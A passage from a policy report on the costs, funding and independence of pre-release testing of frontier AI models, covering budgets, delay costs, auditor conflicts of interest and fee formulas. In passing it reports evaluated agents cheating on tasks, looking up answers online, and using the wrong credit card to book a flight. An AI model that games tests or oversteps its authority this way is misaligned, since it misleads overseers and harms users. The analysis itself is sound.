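| Engineers | $160,000 | $810,000 | $350,000 a year each (Institute for Progress) | 4 people for 6 weeks; 10 for 12 weeks |
| Biology and security specialists | $40,000 | $240,000 | Same rate | 2 people for 3 weeks; 6 for 6 weeks |
| Support staff and overhead | $40,000 | $280,000 | 20% to 27% of the two lines above, from the same cost model | None |
| Computing | $20,000 | $200,000 | Limits of 10 million and 50 million tokens, as in AISI's tests | 100 or 200 tasks, 10 attempts each, $2 per million tokens |
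| New human comparison group | $0 | $120,000 | None | 1,200 hours at $100 |
| Share of a laboratory trial | $0 | $190,000 | $1.9 million for the trial (METR) | Ten models share it |
| Secure facilities | $20,000 | $200,000 | None | Whole amount |
| **Tester's costs** | **$280,000** | **$2,040,000** | | |
| Developer's own staff | $80,000 | $640,000 | None | 2 people for 4 weeks; 8 for 8 weeks; $10,000 a week each |
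| **Total** | **$360,000** | **$2,680,000** | | |

Brundage and colleagues arrived at similar numbers for audits. They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels of assurance, and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The two higher levels, with continuous access, could cost several million dollars a year. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all these estimates depend on similar guesses about how many people are needed.

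Computing makes up only 6% to 7% of the total cost in both cases. A full test is therefore hard on a small company, which would save very little even if its model cost almost nothing to run.

The budget also leaves out the cost of developing the tests. The Institute for Progress proposes that a fully equipped CAISI spend $24.6 million a year developing evaluations and standards, excluding computing and most overhead. That would add $615,000 to the cost of each test if CAISI ran 40 a year, or nearly $2.5 million if it ran ten, which is more than the tester's whole bill in the high case.

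A testing body with few clients has a high cost per test even if it is well run. The Institute for Progress expects that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, which would lower the cost over time. That seems optimistic, given how quickly models have outgrown METR's tasks and the biology question sets.

### Thirty days of waiting

Hassabis's plan allows up to 30 days for the test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, both mention a similar period of at least 20 business days (four weeks), as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

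Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $1 billion in its first year, spread evenly. Thirty days of sales would be worth $1 billion × 30 ÷ 365, or about $82 million, which is about 30 times the cost of the most expensive test in the budget above. Companies that object to testing are likely to quote a figure like this.

The delay postpones $82 million of sales, but the company will make many of them later. If the model stays on sale for a full year regardless of its release date, all the income arrives 30 days late. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that costs the company about $8 million.

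The loss is larger if a successor will replace the model on a fixed date, because the developer then can't make up the month lost at the start. Even so, many customers will keep paying for the developer's older model during the delay. If they provide 60% of the expected income, the company loses $33 million in sales. If it would have spent half of that on computing to serve customers, it loses about $16 million in profit.

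The cost could also exceed $82 million if a rival launches during the wait and wins customers who never come back. This risk is smaller when the rival must also wait for a test, which is one reason the leading labs might prefer a rule that covers everyone to a voluntary one.

Some of the 30 days may cost the developer nothing, because it would have spent them on its own checks anyway. If the tester starts on a late version and delays the launch by only ten days, the postponed sales fall to $27 million. OpenAI waited 13 days between the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and its general release, and had some paying customers throughout.

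For a product with $1 billion in annual sales, each day of delay postpones $2.7 million in sales, about the cost of the whole test in the high case. Even if only a fifth of that is lost profit, a leading lab has good reason to pay for a second team of testers if that would cut the delay by a week. The lab should care more about the tester's speed than its fee.

A month's delay costs a start-up with no product on sale a month's spending without income. A company that spends $1.5 million a month and has $12 million in the bank can last eight months, and the delay uses up one of them. Its staff can work on the next model in the meantime, so the money is not all wasted, but the company still has to find it. A later section covers how many firms would drop out for this reason.

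### Testing as a share of training

Supporters of compulsory testing often argue that it costs a trivial amount compared with training. Hugging Face makes a version of this argument, calling benchmark runs "a rounding error" for models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train, but it warns that the runs already cost too much for many independent evaluators.

The argument holds for the largest models. The budget above is between 0.07% and 0.54% of the cost of a $500 million training run. Adding the $16 million of lost profit from the example in which a successor replaces the model on a fixed date would raise that to about 4%, which is noticeable but would hardly stop a launch.

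For a $5 million training run, the same test costs 7% to 54% as much as the training. Adding a month's spending of $1.5 million raises the range to 37% to 84%. That is a significant expense, and a company that had to test several models a year could spend more on tests than on training.

Few models that cost $5 million to train would need a full test under most of the schemes described earlier. A $5 million run uses far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold based on computation would exempt it. A threshold based on benchmark scores might not, especially if the developer started from an existing open-weight model or trained on a stronger model's outputs. If the developer started from an open-weight model, the tester could save money by reusing the original model's results and testing only what the new developer had changed.

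Comparing the cost of a test with the cost of training also slightly understates the burden on small companies and overstates it for large ones, or the reverse, depending on what each company counts as training. Failed runs, experiments and salaries can cost far more than the final run. A fairer comparison would use everything the developer spent on the model, but companies rarely publish that figure.

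### Will tests become cheaper?

Longer tasks push up the cost of a test the most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, roughly to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. A 40-hour task would need 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Redwood Research found that among tasks AI completes successfully, its cost relative to a person's does not rise with the length of the task. That is consistent with AISI's result, since a person's cost also rises with the hours. But a tester also pays for failed attempts, which often run until they reach the limit.

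Tests of agents are also harder to shorten. Researchers can cut some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, according to Hugging Face. For agents, the best reduction so far is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Even that much shortening may not suit a safety test, since a shorter benchmark could rank models correctly but leave out the one dangerous task a model can do.

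Falling prices reduce the cost of pre-release testing less than they appear to. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. But a pre-release tester has to run the newest model, which usually sells at the top price, and cannot wait for a cheaper one to match it. Cottier, however, argues from the same trend that an expensive test is worth paying for now, because many people will soon be able to afford the capabilities it reveals.

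AI can take over some of the staff's work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing* used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for faults in benchmark tasks, at an average of about $0.60 per task. A person paid $100 an hour who spent 15 minutes on each task would cost $25 per task. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time to set up a benchmark from about a week of one person's work to hours, and used AI to search the records of their tests. The search found agents looking up the answers online and one that used the wrong credit card to book a flight. People still have to check such findings, particularly when the AI that produced them comes from the company under test.

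By a rough calculation, these pressures could nearly cancel out. AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task the best models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. If token use rises in proportion and the price per token stays the same, the $200,000 computing cost in the high budget would grow to about $1.2 million in a year. If AI halved staff and overhead costs over the same period, including the developer's, it would save just under $1 million, and the total would hardly change. With AISI's lower estimate of growth in token use, the total would fall by about $500,000.

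Brundage and colleagues also expect automation to save money, but think testers may need to spend the savings on more computing as the stakes rise. Even if the total stays the same, shifting spending from fixed costs to computing would help a small developer whose model is cheap to run.

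## Deciding who pays and who picks the tester

The leading labs can easily afford to pay for testing. What matters more is how much influence over the result they get in return.

A company that buys an outside check usually pays the fee, chooses who does the work, and decides whether to hire the same firm again. The designer of a testing scheme can take away any one of these powers and leave the others. The debate over industry funding is mostly about the fee, but the power to choose and rehire the tester may do more damage.

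### How a result bends without a bribe

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency that rates bonds for the companies issuing them. The agency privately learns whether a bond looks good or bad and proposes a rating. The issuer sees the rating first and pays only if it wants the rating published. No issuer wants to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only for good ratings. But if the agency calls a bad bond good and the bond defaults, investors realise they were misled and ignore the agency from then on.

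The agency therefore compares the fee with what it expects to lose. It inflates the rating if

F > e × p × R

where F is the fee, e is the probability that the agency's private information is correct, p is the probability that a bad bond defaults, and R is the value of the future business it would lose.

The same calculation applies to an AI tester. Suppose a tester earns $2 million only if its report is favourable, and its reputation is worth $20 million in future work. It has found signs of a dangerous ability and is 90% sure they are real. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing an incident that exposes the false report, the expected cost of passing it is 0.9 × 0.05 × $20 million, or $900,000, which is less than the $2 million fee. An honest report would be more profitable only if a dangerous model's chance of causing such an incident were above about 11%.

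Few testers would make this calculation deliberately. A tester is more likely to resolve doubtful results in the client's favour, and AI tests produce plenty of them. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. A tester that needed the client's money could have chosen whichever figure suited the client and defended it in good faith.

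Paying in advance, whatever the result, removes this temptation. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the three main rating agencies to agree to upfront fees. Bolton and colleagues found that in their model such a rule stops agencies from inflating ratings, but issuers can still collect several opinions and publish the best one. To prevent that, agencies would have to publish every rating an issuer commissions. An agency that is paid whatever the result also has less reason to work carefully, so somebody has to check its methods.

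Choosing among testers can distort results even if every tester is honest. Suppose three testers each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that hires all three and publishes only the most favorable report has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting one that misses the ability.

This is why Bolton and colleagues found that, under a broad range of conditions, investors and issuers together do worse with two competing agencies than with one. The second agency adds information, but it also lets an issuer go elsewhere if it dislikes a rating. Two honest agencies are still better than one dishonest one, and requiring every issuer to buy both ratings would be better than free competition. The result is a problem for schemes in which licensed verifiers compete for developers' business, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, unless developers have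 to disclose every verifier they approached.

A client that can rehire its tester has influence over later reports as well. In the model, a rating agency is more likely to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings it large or repeated business. If the rules covered only about five developers, every client of an AI tester would be a large, repeat customer.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of what happens when companies lose these powers comes from factories in western India, so it applies to AI only by analogy. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants had been required to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The experiment covered plants that hired and paid private audit firms.

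Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened under seemingly strict rules. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

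For two years, 2009 and 2010, the researchers put a randomly chosen half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under a new auditing system. Each plant had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

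Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked plants that were still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

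Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't hired them, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result. Some false reporting continued, as auditors in the new system still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where the re-checks found only 14%.

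Plants in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think this reflects how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour where a bad report had serious consequences. SAFA has announced no penalties, so even a perfectly independent tester might not change behaviour much.

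The experiment cannot show which of the four parts caused the results, because each plant got all four or none. The sample was too small to test the parts separately. One hint that paying for accuracy had an effect is that reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But the bonus started for every auditor in the new system at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have caused the jump.

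Duflo and colleagues also had reasons to expect that some parts of the design would fail on their own. If a central pool pays auditors but the plant still chooses them, they have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to cover the measurements, and without re-checks, auditors may keep a higher fee without doing more work. A designer who copies only the pooled fee, which is the easiest part for industry to accept, can't cite the experiment as support.

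The scheme also had 42 audit firms in its first year, far more than the number of organisations that can test a frontier model. A re-checker in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same instruments, but there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI model. AI is easier to re-check in one respect, because a tester can store a model and repeat a test on exactly the same version, while a second inspector can't measure the same smoke as the first.

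Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's national audit rules of 2025 adopted only some of the experiment's ideas. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) explains that the rules provide for registered auditors to be assigned at random. The rules also bar auditors from having financial ties to the companies they examine. But Mongabay India reports that companies can also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules leave payment to later government guidelines. Nearly half the posts at the state pollution boards, which are supposed to act on the auditors' reports, were vacant.

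### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Rating agencies originally charged investors to read their ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bond. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general change in the economy or the bond market should have affected both agencies' ratings, so S&P's switch is the likely cause.

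The rise in S&P's ratings was small, averaging about 20% of one rating category (Jiang and colleagues, 2011). It reduced the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only when a bond was likely to bring higher fees or its issuer had more to gain from a better rating. That pattern fits a conflict of interest better than a general change in S&P's standards.

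Still, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switches and found that agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults relative to those paid by investors. The issuer-paid agencies also tended to give their more optimistic ratings to companies that later earned higher profits. One explanation is that a contract with the issuer gave the agency access to private information.

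These findings show that ratings responded to who paid, but they leave open whether investors were worse off. In the 1970s, S&P was rating ordinary corporate bonds and faced a strong competitor. AI testing is more like rating the mortgage-backed securities of the 2000s, which were harder to judge and came mostly from a few large banks.

The point about private information applies to AI too, since testers need confidential access that only the developer can give. But a developer can give that access without paying the tester. METR gets closer access to Anthropic than any other outside evaluator and takes no payment for its evaluations.

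### How AI testers are paid today

OpenAI has published the most detailed terms. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it says it offers all its outside testers compensation, as money, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. It adds that some testers decline and that no payment depends on the result. OpenAI lists METR, Apollo Research and Irregular among the groups whose published assessments it reviewed, but does not say what any of them received. Irregular is a commercial firm, so it presumably charges.

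The promise that pay won't depend on the result serves the same purpose as Cuomo's upfront fee, but OpenAI still chooses the testers and decides which to invite back. The terms also required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. This resembles the loophole that Bolton and colleagues identified, which could let a client suppress a report it disliked. OpenAI described the review as a check for accuracy and confidential information, and has since promised testers more freedom to publish.

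The contract excerpts that OpenAI released also define the agreement's terms as confidential. Read literally, this means a tester could not reveal its fee without OpenAI's consent. That would make it hard for the tester to meet AEF-1's requirement to disclose financial dependence on the developer.

METR refuses money from AI companies and relies mainly on donations. According to METR, it also receives support from the UK AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. Barnes once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding, but METR now turns down all donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR says in *Why donate?* that independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising.

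Donors can have ties to the labs as well. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by Eric Schmidt, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested in Anthropic in 2021. There is no sign that these investments have softened METR's work, but a tester that refuses fees still needs to disclose its donors' holdings.

Free computing is harder to refuse than money. A tester has to run an unreleased model that only the developer can supply, so free use for the test itself creates little obligation. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and Barnes acknowledged that this creates a conflict of interest. These tokens are a payment in kind that probably costs the developer much less than the list price, since it pays only for running the chips. A tester that lost them, however, might have to find hundreds of thousands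 of dollars or stop some of its research.

The simplest fix is to separate the access testers need for a test from the access they use for other work. The developer should provide test access as a condition of the test, with a fixed amount of computing that it cannot reduce halfway through. Testers could buy tokens for their other work at the ordinary price, with money from donors or a common fund.

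Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, announced another arrangement, a partnership with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to design tests. Developers of any size could have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale did not say in the announcement who pays. Letting developers withhold results is reasonable for a service that helps them improve their models, but it would be a serious flaw in a safety check. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so Meta's rivals might also hesitate to give Scale an unreleased model.

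The auditors to be hired under the White House accord will start from the weakest position, since the terms CNA reports do not stop a company from choosing, paying and replacing its own auditor. Gujarat's old system worked much the same way, although a regulator certified the auditors.

The companies could improve on this without waiting for the government. They could sign three-year contracts that they cannot cancel because of a finding, and publish the auditor's name and fee. They could also copy a rule from financial auditing, so that a lab that dismissed a strict auditor would have to explain why. When an American public company changes its auditor, it must tell the SEC within four business days and disclose any recent serious disagreements with the old one.

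### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Power it takes from the developer | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy on developers | Paying its own tester | The developer may still choose a lenient tester |
| Assignment by lot | Choosing and rehiring | There may be too few qualified testers to draw from |
| Assignment by government | Choosing and rehiring | Officials may favour or punish particular companies |
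| Fixed terms | Dismissing the tester early | The tester may want the next contract |
| Random re-checks | None, but false reports become riskier | Both testers may miss the same danger |
| Public funding | Paying | Budget cuts and political pressure |
| Insurers or customers pay | Paying, and perhaps choosing | The new payer may also want good news |

A pooled levy on its own does the least to keep testers independent. It obscures which developer's money pays for which test, but a tester that wants a developer to choose it again still has a reason to please that developer.

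Assigning testers to developers goes further, because a tester gains nothing from a reputation for leniency if developers cannot choose it. Assignment is also rare. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, audited companies hired their own auditors. A lottery prevents favouritism better than an official's decision, provided the official cannot redraw until a preferred name comes up. The lottery needs separate lists of testers for hacking, biology and loss of control, since few organisations are good at all three. Developers should be able to object to a tester over a conflict of interest, but not over its past findings.

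A tester also needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this learning is expensive, as in financial auditing, assignments should last longer than a year. For AI, two or three years seems reasonable. If a new tester were drawn for every model, it would spend much of the 30 days before release getting to know the company.

A fixed term can mean a contract that the developer can't end early, which protects the tester during the work, or compulsory rotation, which makes the tester leave after a set period so that it doesn't become too friendly with the client. When Congress rewrote the rules for financial auditors in 2002, three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat already required rotation after three years, and its auditors still filed false reports because the next plant wanted a lenient auditor too.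 Rotation works better when someone other than the client chooses the replacement.

Re-checks reduce the tester's incentive to pass a dangerous model by raising the chance of exposure. In the earlier example, the tester had a 5% chance of exposure and gained from a false pass. If there is also a 20% chance that a second team repeats the test and finds the danger, the chance of exposure rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.8, or 24%. The expected cost of a false pass then rises from $900,000 to about $4.3 million, more than twice the $2 million fee. If a full repeat costs the same as the original test, repeating one test in five adds an average of $400,000 per test. Repeating only the most important parts would cost less.

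The second team would have to be good enough to find what the first one hid. Paying for accuracy is difficult for the same reason, since the payer needs to know the right answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal that would suit AI well, in which the payer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could ask a developer to train a model with a hidden fault, then slip it in among the models awaiting a test and pay a bonus to the teams that find the fault. False alarms should reduce the bonus, or testers would learn to report danger everywhere.

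Insurers and customers lose money if a model fails, which is a reason to have them pay for testing. Before 1974, ratings paid for by investors were lower than Moody's, which suggests that this kind of arrangement can make a rater stricter. But an investor who already owns a bond wants a high rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters lean towards what their paying clients would prefer, though less so when sophisticated investors are watching. Similarly, a bank that has built its customer service on a model would not welcome a report that led to the model being withdrawn. An insurer is a better payer before it sells the policy than afterwards. Neither insurers nor customers would bear the full cost of a disaster that mainly hurt other people, so both might pay for too little testing of biological risks.

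Public funding avoids these commercial pressures, but a government can also want a particular result, for example when a national champion is about to release a model. Publicly funded testing works best alongside an assigned private tester, because different incentives could bias each one's results.

### A design in three phases

ARI, the advocacy group whose coverage threshold appears earlier, has the most complete plan for combining these remedies. It would divide testing into five risk areas: biological, nuclear and similar weapons; hacking; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. In each area, the choice of tester would go through up to three phases.

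In phase one, government staff examine every covered developer, because ARI believes there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet. In phase two, each developer also selects one accredited private verifier to examine it. In phase three, two private verifiers examine the developer in each area. The developer selects one and the government assigns the other.

An area would move to the next phase only when the regulator certifies, against fixed criteria, that there are enough accredited verifiers. Hacking would probably move first, since its tests are the easiest to score. Loss of control might stay in phase one for years. The government would keep doing a share of the examinations in every area and phase so that its staff can still tell good work from bad. It would also always decide for itself whether a developer's safety plan is adequate, and verifiers would check only whether the developer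 follows the plan.

Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, and the fund would pay the verifiers. ARI's proposal would also limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer, rotate verifiers and government teams, and restrict moves between examiners and the companies they examine. Verifiers would have some protection from lawsuits while the government was examining the same area, but would lose it once the public depended mainly on their work. In the terms of the ratings model, verifiers would then have more to lose from a false pass just as the government's own check became weaker.

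Letting the developer choose one of its two examiners has some value, even if it seems like a concession to industry. The developer can pick an examiner that understands its systems, and new examiners can win business by doing good work. The second examiner makes leniency easier to notice, since any marked difference between the two reports would lead to a review. The examiners should submit their reports before seeing each other's. Otherwise they could avoid a review by agreeing on a compromise.

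Phase three has a more serious weakness. A verifier that the government assigns to one developer may hope that another developer will select it next year, so it could still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Gujarat avoided this problem with its re-checkers, because the engineering colleges could never work for the plants they visited. The regulator could do the same by keeping two lists and allowing each verifier on only one. But strong re-checks might be enough, since Gujarat's ordinary auditors reported more honestly at assigned plants even while selling audits to others.

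The revenue limit could also leave very few verifiers. Suppose the rules cover five developers, each verifier works in only one area, all fees are equal, and no verifier may get more than 25% of its revenue from one developer. Each verifier would need at least four clients, but phase three creates only ten jobs per area, two for each developer, which is enough for two verifiers. Both would have to examine every developer, so there would be nothing to choose or assign. With a limit of 50%, there could be up to five verifiers with two clients each, but losing one client would halve a verifier's income. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market. In such a small market, a guaranteed income from the fund for the length of the assignment would probably protect verifiers better than a strict limit.

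The plan's other weak point is phase one, which depends on Congress giving the government enough money and freedom to hire. If Congress does not, the examinations will be superficial or the regulator will face pressure to certify a private market before one really exists.

### Whether only industry can pay

Hassabis's case for industry funding is strongest on staffing. Barnes wrote that rapidly rising pay at the labs makes it harder for METR to hire. Scale AI also argues that a government testing operation would be slow and expensive to build and probably couldn't keep up with demand, though Scale has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

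Donors have nevertheless provided more than this argument suggests. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress but does not do confidential pre-release tests, received a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. Together, these come to about $94 million, compared with the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress thinks a fully equipped CAISI would need. Some of the commitments may cover several years, and donors can lose interest, so a compulsory system should not depend on donations. But independent groups can raise enough to pay for serious work without the labs' money.

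Governments could afford it too, since $84 million is less than 1% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The main obstacle to public funding is political. Taxpayers could also fairly ask why they should pay to check products that make a few companies rich.

Even if industry must pay for testing, companies need not choose their own testers. A compulsory levy would raise the same money for salaries and chips, and someone other than the developers could decide who gets it. Developers can reasonably ask for testers who are competent, discreet and quick, and the rules can require this without giving developers a veto over who is chosen.

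SAFA's founders could try this before any law requires it. They could commit three years of funding that no member can withdraw over a result, and let a panel with no lab employees draw a tester for each risk area. A second team could then repeat one test in five. A tester that reported unfavorable results would keep its contract, even though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still pay for everything.

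## Setting the fees

If developers pay for testing, there has to be a formula for dividing the cost among them. The formula matters little to the richest labs, but it can affect whether a small developer can afford to take part. It also determines how much of the tester's income comes from any one company. No fee formula for SAFA was public by early December 2026, so the real examples below come from bodies that regulate medicines, auditors and brokerage firms, and are evidence only by analogy.

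The calculations use an invented case in which a testing body spends $150 million a year on 30 tests for 11 developers. Four large developers each have $30 billion in revenue and submit five models a year. Three medium ones each have $1 billion and submit two models, and four small ones each have $25 million and submit one. The budget is $5 million per test. This is well above the earlier estimate of what one test costs because the body also has to develop new tests, repeat some tests with a second team and retest models after release.

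### Equal fees and fees per test

If every member paid the same fee, each of the 11 developers would pay $13.6 million. That is 0.05% of a large developer's revenue but 55% of a small one's, so small developers would leave or never join.

Regulators charge equal fees only when the amounts are tiny. FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule* sets a flat $1,200 a year for brokerage firms with up to $1 million in revenue. FINRA's *Schedule of Registration and Exam Fees* sets even the one-off joining fee by firm size, from $7,500 to $55,000.

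Charging per test seems fairer because developers that cause more work pay more. At $5 million a test, a large developer pays $25 million a year (0.08% of its revenue), a medium one $10 million (1%) and a small one $5 million (20%).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies this way for part of its work. For the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, an application that needs clinical data costs $4,600,753, and one that doesn't costs half as much, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The company pays when it applies, so the fee does not depend on the decision. BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* quotes Steven Grossman, a consultant, as saying that the money pays for timely reviews and more reviewers but does not buy approval.

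Two of the FDA's fee rules for drugs would suit AI testing. A company whose application is rejected can usually resubmit it without paying again. An AI developer that fixed a dangerous weakness should likewise get its second test free. The FDA also charges no application fee for a supplement, a request to change an approved drug. If an AI tester charged $5 million to examine an updated model, developers would have a strong reason to describe large changes as small ones.

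A tester funded by fees per test also has an unsteady income. If developers release fewer models one year, its revenue falls, but it still has to pay its specialists. Congress dealt with this problem at the FDA by limiting application fees to 20% of the revenue from drug fees, as the agency's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) explains. The rest comes from a yearly charge on drugs already on the market, currently $416,857 per product.

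The FDA starts with the total it needs to collect and works backwards to the fee:

application fee = 0.2 × R ÷ N

Here R is the year's target for fee revenue and N is the number of full-fee applications the agency expects, counting each half-fee application as half. If N falls, the fee rises, which protects the agency's budget but could cause large fee increases in a small market like AI. In the invented case, a drop from 30 tests to 20 would raise the price of a test from $5 million to $7.5 million if fees per test had to cover the whole budget.

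### Levies in proportion to size

A revenue levy gives each developer the same share of the bill as its share of the group's revenue:

developer's fee = budget × developer's revenue ÷ total revenue of all developers

The 11 developers have combined revenue of $123.1 billion, so each pays 0.12% of its revenue. A large developer pays $36.6 million, a medium one $1.2 million and a small one about $30,000.

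The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of American public companies, uses the same formula with market value in place of revenue. According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the board averages each company's monthly market value over the previous year and divides that average by the total for all paying companies. A company worth $75 million or less generally pays nothing. Investment funds pay only if they are worth more than $500 million, and just a tenth of their value counts.

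For 2026, the PCAOB had a budget of $362.1 million and a levy of $306.0 million (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). Public companies and funds were to pay $280.3 million of the levy, and brokers and dealers the other $25.7 million. A company with 1% of the total market value would owe about $2.8 million. The board has since approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC has yet to approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

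Most of this money comes from the auditors' clients rather than from the accounting firms that the PCAOB inspects. An AI scheme could similarly charge developers a levy to fund a supervisor that inspects the testers. Developers might still want the supervisor to go easy on a lenient tester, but any influence they had on the test results would be less direct.

Market value is harder to use for AI because many developers have no publicly traded shares and their value changes sharply with each investment round. Suppose investors value each large developer in the invented case at $600 billion, each medium one at $20 billion and each small one at $1 billion. Under a levy based on market value, a small developer would pay about $61,000, twice its bill under the revenue levy.

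That may be reasonable for a start-up with rich investors. A revenue levy has the opposite fault, since a lab that hasn't started selling anything pays nothing. One solution is to charge a percentage of yearly revenue or yearly spending on AI development, whichever is larger. At 0.12%, a start-up with $25 million in revenue that spent $500 million on AI development would owe $600,000.

The rules also have to define which revenue counts. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so a levy on all its revenue would charge it far more than Anthropic for similar models. A levy on AI revenue alone would require Google to decide how much of its search income comes from AI, and give it a reason to choose a low figure. FINRA faces a simpler version of this problem and excludes commodities income from its calculation. An AI body might find it easier to check spending on training and running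 models than a split of revenue.

### FINRA's sliding scale

FINRA's main charge on revenue, the Gross Income Assessment, works like an income tax with bands. In 2026 a firm pays $1,200 on its first $1 million of revenue, 0.1827% on the part between $1 million and $25 million, and 0.3909% on the part between $25 million and $50 million. The rate then falls to 0.0779% on the part up to $100 million and 0.0549% on the part up to $5 billion, before rising to 0.0597% up to $25 billion and 0.1286% above that.

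| Firm's yearly revenue | Assessment at 2026 rates | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1,200 | 0.12% |
| $25 million | $45,000 | 0.18% |
| $50 million | $143,000 | 0.29% |
| $1 billion | $676,000 | 0.07% |
| $30 billion | $21.2 million | 0.07% |

FINRA's heaviest rate falls on fairly small firms. When a firm grows from $25 million to $50 million in annual revenue, its assessment triples, and it then pays about four times as large a share of its revenue as a firm with $1 billion. If the testing body in the invented case used FINRA's scale and increased every rate by 72% to raise $150 million, a small developer would still pay only about $78,000, which is more than double the simple revenue levy but far below the price of a test.

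FINRA bases its three main fees on a firm's revenue, trading and registered staff because these drive FINRA's own costs, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). In 2026 a firm pays $225 to $245 for each registered person, depending on how many it has.

An AI body could combine charges in a similar way, for example by raising 20% of its budget from fees per test and 80% from a revenue levy. In the invented case, the fee would be $1 million per test. A small developer would pay a total of 4% of its revenue, much less than if fees per test covered the whole budget but over 30 times what it would pay under the levy alone.

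### Tiers and waivers

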